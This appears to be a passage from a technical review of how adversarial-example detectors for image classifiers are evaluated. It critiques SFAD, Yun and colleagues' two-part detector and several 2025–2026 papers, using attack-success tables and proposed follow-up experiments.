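| Share of PGD attacks on which the system was safe | Attack on the real classifier | Attack on one substitute | Attack on the other substitute |
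|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 57.9% | 26.3% | 23.0% |
| ε = 0.1 | 66.7% | 17.7% | 13.9% |

With a budget of 0.05, the system gave a wrong answer on 42% of the images attacked directly and on 77% of those made for the second substitute. An attacker who has the real classifier can also train a substitute, so the zero-knowledge success rate is at least 77% in this test. SFAD therefore fails the first test against PGD on CIFAR-10, even without an adaptive attack. It did much better on MNIST, keeping the system safe on 98% or more of the high-confidence and Carlini-Wagner attacks. Its performance there against an informed attacker is unknown.

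### A Few Large Shifts: 21% or 93%

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun and colleagues answer more of the audit questions about the two-part detector than most papers do about theirs. They set the threshold on 5,000 clean images, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%, and measured 5.6% on 5,000 others. At the same threshold, the detector rejected 79% of clean but pixelated images and 35% of clean but noisy ones. New thresholds set on such images brought both rates back to about 5%.

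The paper and Carlini and Wagner use different names for levels of attacker knowledge. The paper's "limited knowledge" attacker, who has access to the classifier but does not know about the detector, is Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker.

The results against these unaware attackers look excellent, but two of them are inconsistent. The paper gives an AUC of 99.99% for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which would guarantee a detection rate of at least 99.8% at a 5% false-positive rate. Another table gives a detection rate of only 88.9% at that false-positive rate, and only 93.9% at a false-positive rate of 50%. AutoAttack normally doesn't change images that the classifier already misclassifies, which are 7.5% of the clean images here. If the second calculation counts those unchanged images as attacks, that would explain much of the gap.

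The adaptive tests measure robust accuracy as one minus the joint success rate, over images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Most of them use PGD with 50 steps on a weighted sum in which λ weights the detector's score. The score depends on ranks, which have no useful gradient, so the attack computes the real score but follows the gradient of a smooth approximation. Athalye and colleagues introduced this technique for defences that block gradients. The results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

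| Attack | Classifier | Robust accuracy at 5% FPR | Robust accuracy at 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal gradient descent | Ordinary | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.25 | Ordinary | 23.4% | 74.8% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | Ordinary | 22.6% | 73.0% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | Ordinary | 20.7% | 68.5% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.25 | Adversarially trained | 93.6% | 97.3% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | Adversarially trained | 93.5% | 97.0% |
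| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | Adversarially trained | 93.3% | 96.3% |

With an ordinary classifier, an informed attacker succeeds on 77% to 79% of images at a 5% false-positive rate. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that this attack severely challenges the detector. The rise to 93% comes from replacing the classifier with an adversarially trained one while keeping the same kind of detector.

The 93% is possible, though it would be a strong result for a small add-on detector. Suppose the adversarially trained classifier labels 87% of clean images correctly, as Mądry and colleagues' does. Robust accuracy with detection over the whole test set would then be between 76% and 81%, allowing for the detector wrongly rejecting up to 5% of clean images. By Tramèr's theorem, this implies a classifier whose robust accuracy at 4/255 is close to the 79% that researchers had reached by 2022.

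Another experiment in the paper makes the result harder to interpret. Yun and colleagues paired the detector with three adversarially trained classifiers of different strengths.

| Robust accuracy of the classifier alone | Robust accuracy with the detector |
|---|---|
| 6.8% | 77.4% |
| 12.7% | 74.6% |
| 55.9% | 83.1% |

The weakest of these classifiers is barely more robust than an ordinary one, yet adding the detector brings the pair to 77%. Adversarial training may change the network's internal responses so that the detector's score is much harder to suppress. The attack may also work badly on these networks. A looser threshold could also explain the result, because the table omits the false-positive rate, and the detector reaches about 70% with an ordinary classifier at a false-positive rate of 50%.

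The attack on the pair could be improved. Robust accuracy fell each time λ rose, for both classifiers and at both thresholds shown, and the highest value tried was 1, so a larger λ might lower it further. The results are also averages over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between runs for an ordinary classifier with λ at 1. Taking the worst outcome for each image would probably give a lower figure.

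The researchers took 1,000 images that already fooled the ordinary classifier and compared the direction that strengthens the wrong label with the direction that lowers the first of the detector's two measurements. They were largely opposite for 99.8% of the images. Orthogonal gradient descent was designed for this situation, but the paper reports it only for the ordinary classifier.

Yun and colleagues also ran SimBA, an attack that uses trial and error instead of gradients, to check for misleading gradients. With 1,000 queries, it cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 5.5%, while the system with the detector stayed at 97.6%. However, SimBA queried only the classifier and didn't use the detector's score, so this is another zero-knowledge test and can't show whether the detector's gradients mislead an attacker.

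A few additional experiments could tell real strength from a failed attack:

1. Split the 93% into images that keep the right label and images that the detector rejects, and record the scores of both groups. Many correctly labelled images with very low scores would mean that the attack spent too much of its budget on the detector.
2. Run the weighted attack with λ at 2, 4 and 8, with several hundred steps and many random starts, and count an image as broken if any run breaks it.
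3. Run selective and orthogonal gradient descent on the adversarially trained pair, starting both from clean images and from images that already fool the classifier.
4. Run a trial-and-error attack that sees the classifier's output and the detector's score, and keeps a change only if it helps with both goals together.
5. Raise the budget in steps to 16/255, 32/255 and beyond. Robust accuracy should fall steadily towards zero.

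The fourth experiment is the most informative. If trial and error breaks images that the gradient attack could not, the 93% reflects a weak attack. If robust accuracy stays near 93% at 8/255 in every experiment and collapses at larger budgets, that would be much stronger evidence that the defense works, though not proof. The pair remains unbroken, but how much it protects will be uncertain until someone runs such tests.

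### Five recent tests

The same questions apply to individual tests in other papers from 2025 and 2026. The five examples below illustrate different gaps, but a sample this small and hand-picked can't show how common each gap is.

| Test | Tier | Metric | False-positive rate | Joint success reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, weighted-sum PGD | Perfect knowledge | Robust accuracy with detection | 5% to 50% | Yes, as one minus robust accuracy |
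| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, attacks on the verifier | Perfect knowledge | AUC, detection rate, bypass rate | 1% and about 5% | Nearly: the bypass rate covers attacks that fooled the classifier |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, adaptive attack on GeoDetect | Perfect knowledge | AUC | None fixed | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, adaptive attack on USAD | Perfect knowledge | Share of adversarial batches detected | About 5% of clean batches | No |
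| SAEgis, M-Attack on photographs | Zero knowledge | Precision and detection rate | Target of 2% | No |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's figures need only a small correction. For PGD on CIFAR-10, the bypass rate of 57.2% corresponds to a joint success rate between 55.1% and 57.2%.

This conversion isn't possible for GeoDetect, because the joint success rate also depends on a threshold and on how often the attack fooled the model. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues could calculate that rate from the scores and labels of their attacked inputs, without running new attacks.

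USAD's detection rate is measured per batch. An attacker who needs one image to be mislabelled cares whether the detector accepts the batch containing it and whether the classifier still mislabels it. An evaluator could report the share of mislabelled images that are in accepted batches, for batches with different proportions of clean images.

The SAEgis evaluation lacks an attack that misleads the model while keeping the detector's count of suspicious features low. The M-Attack results do not show how hard it would be to build one.
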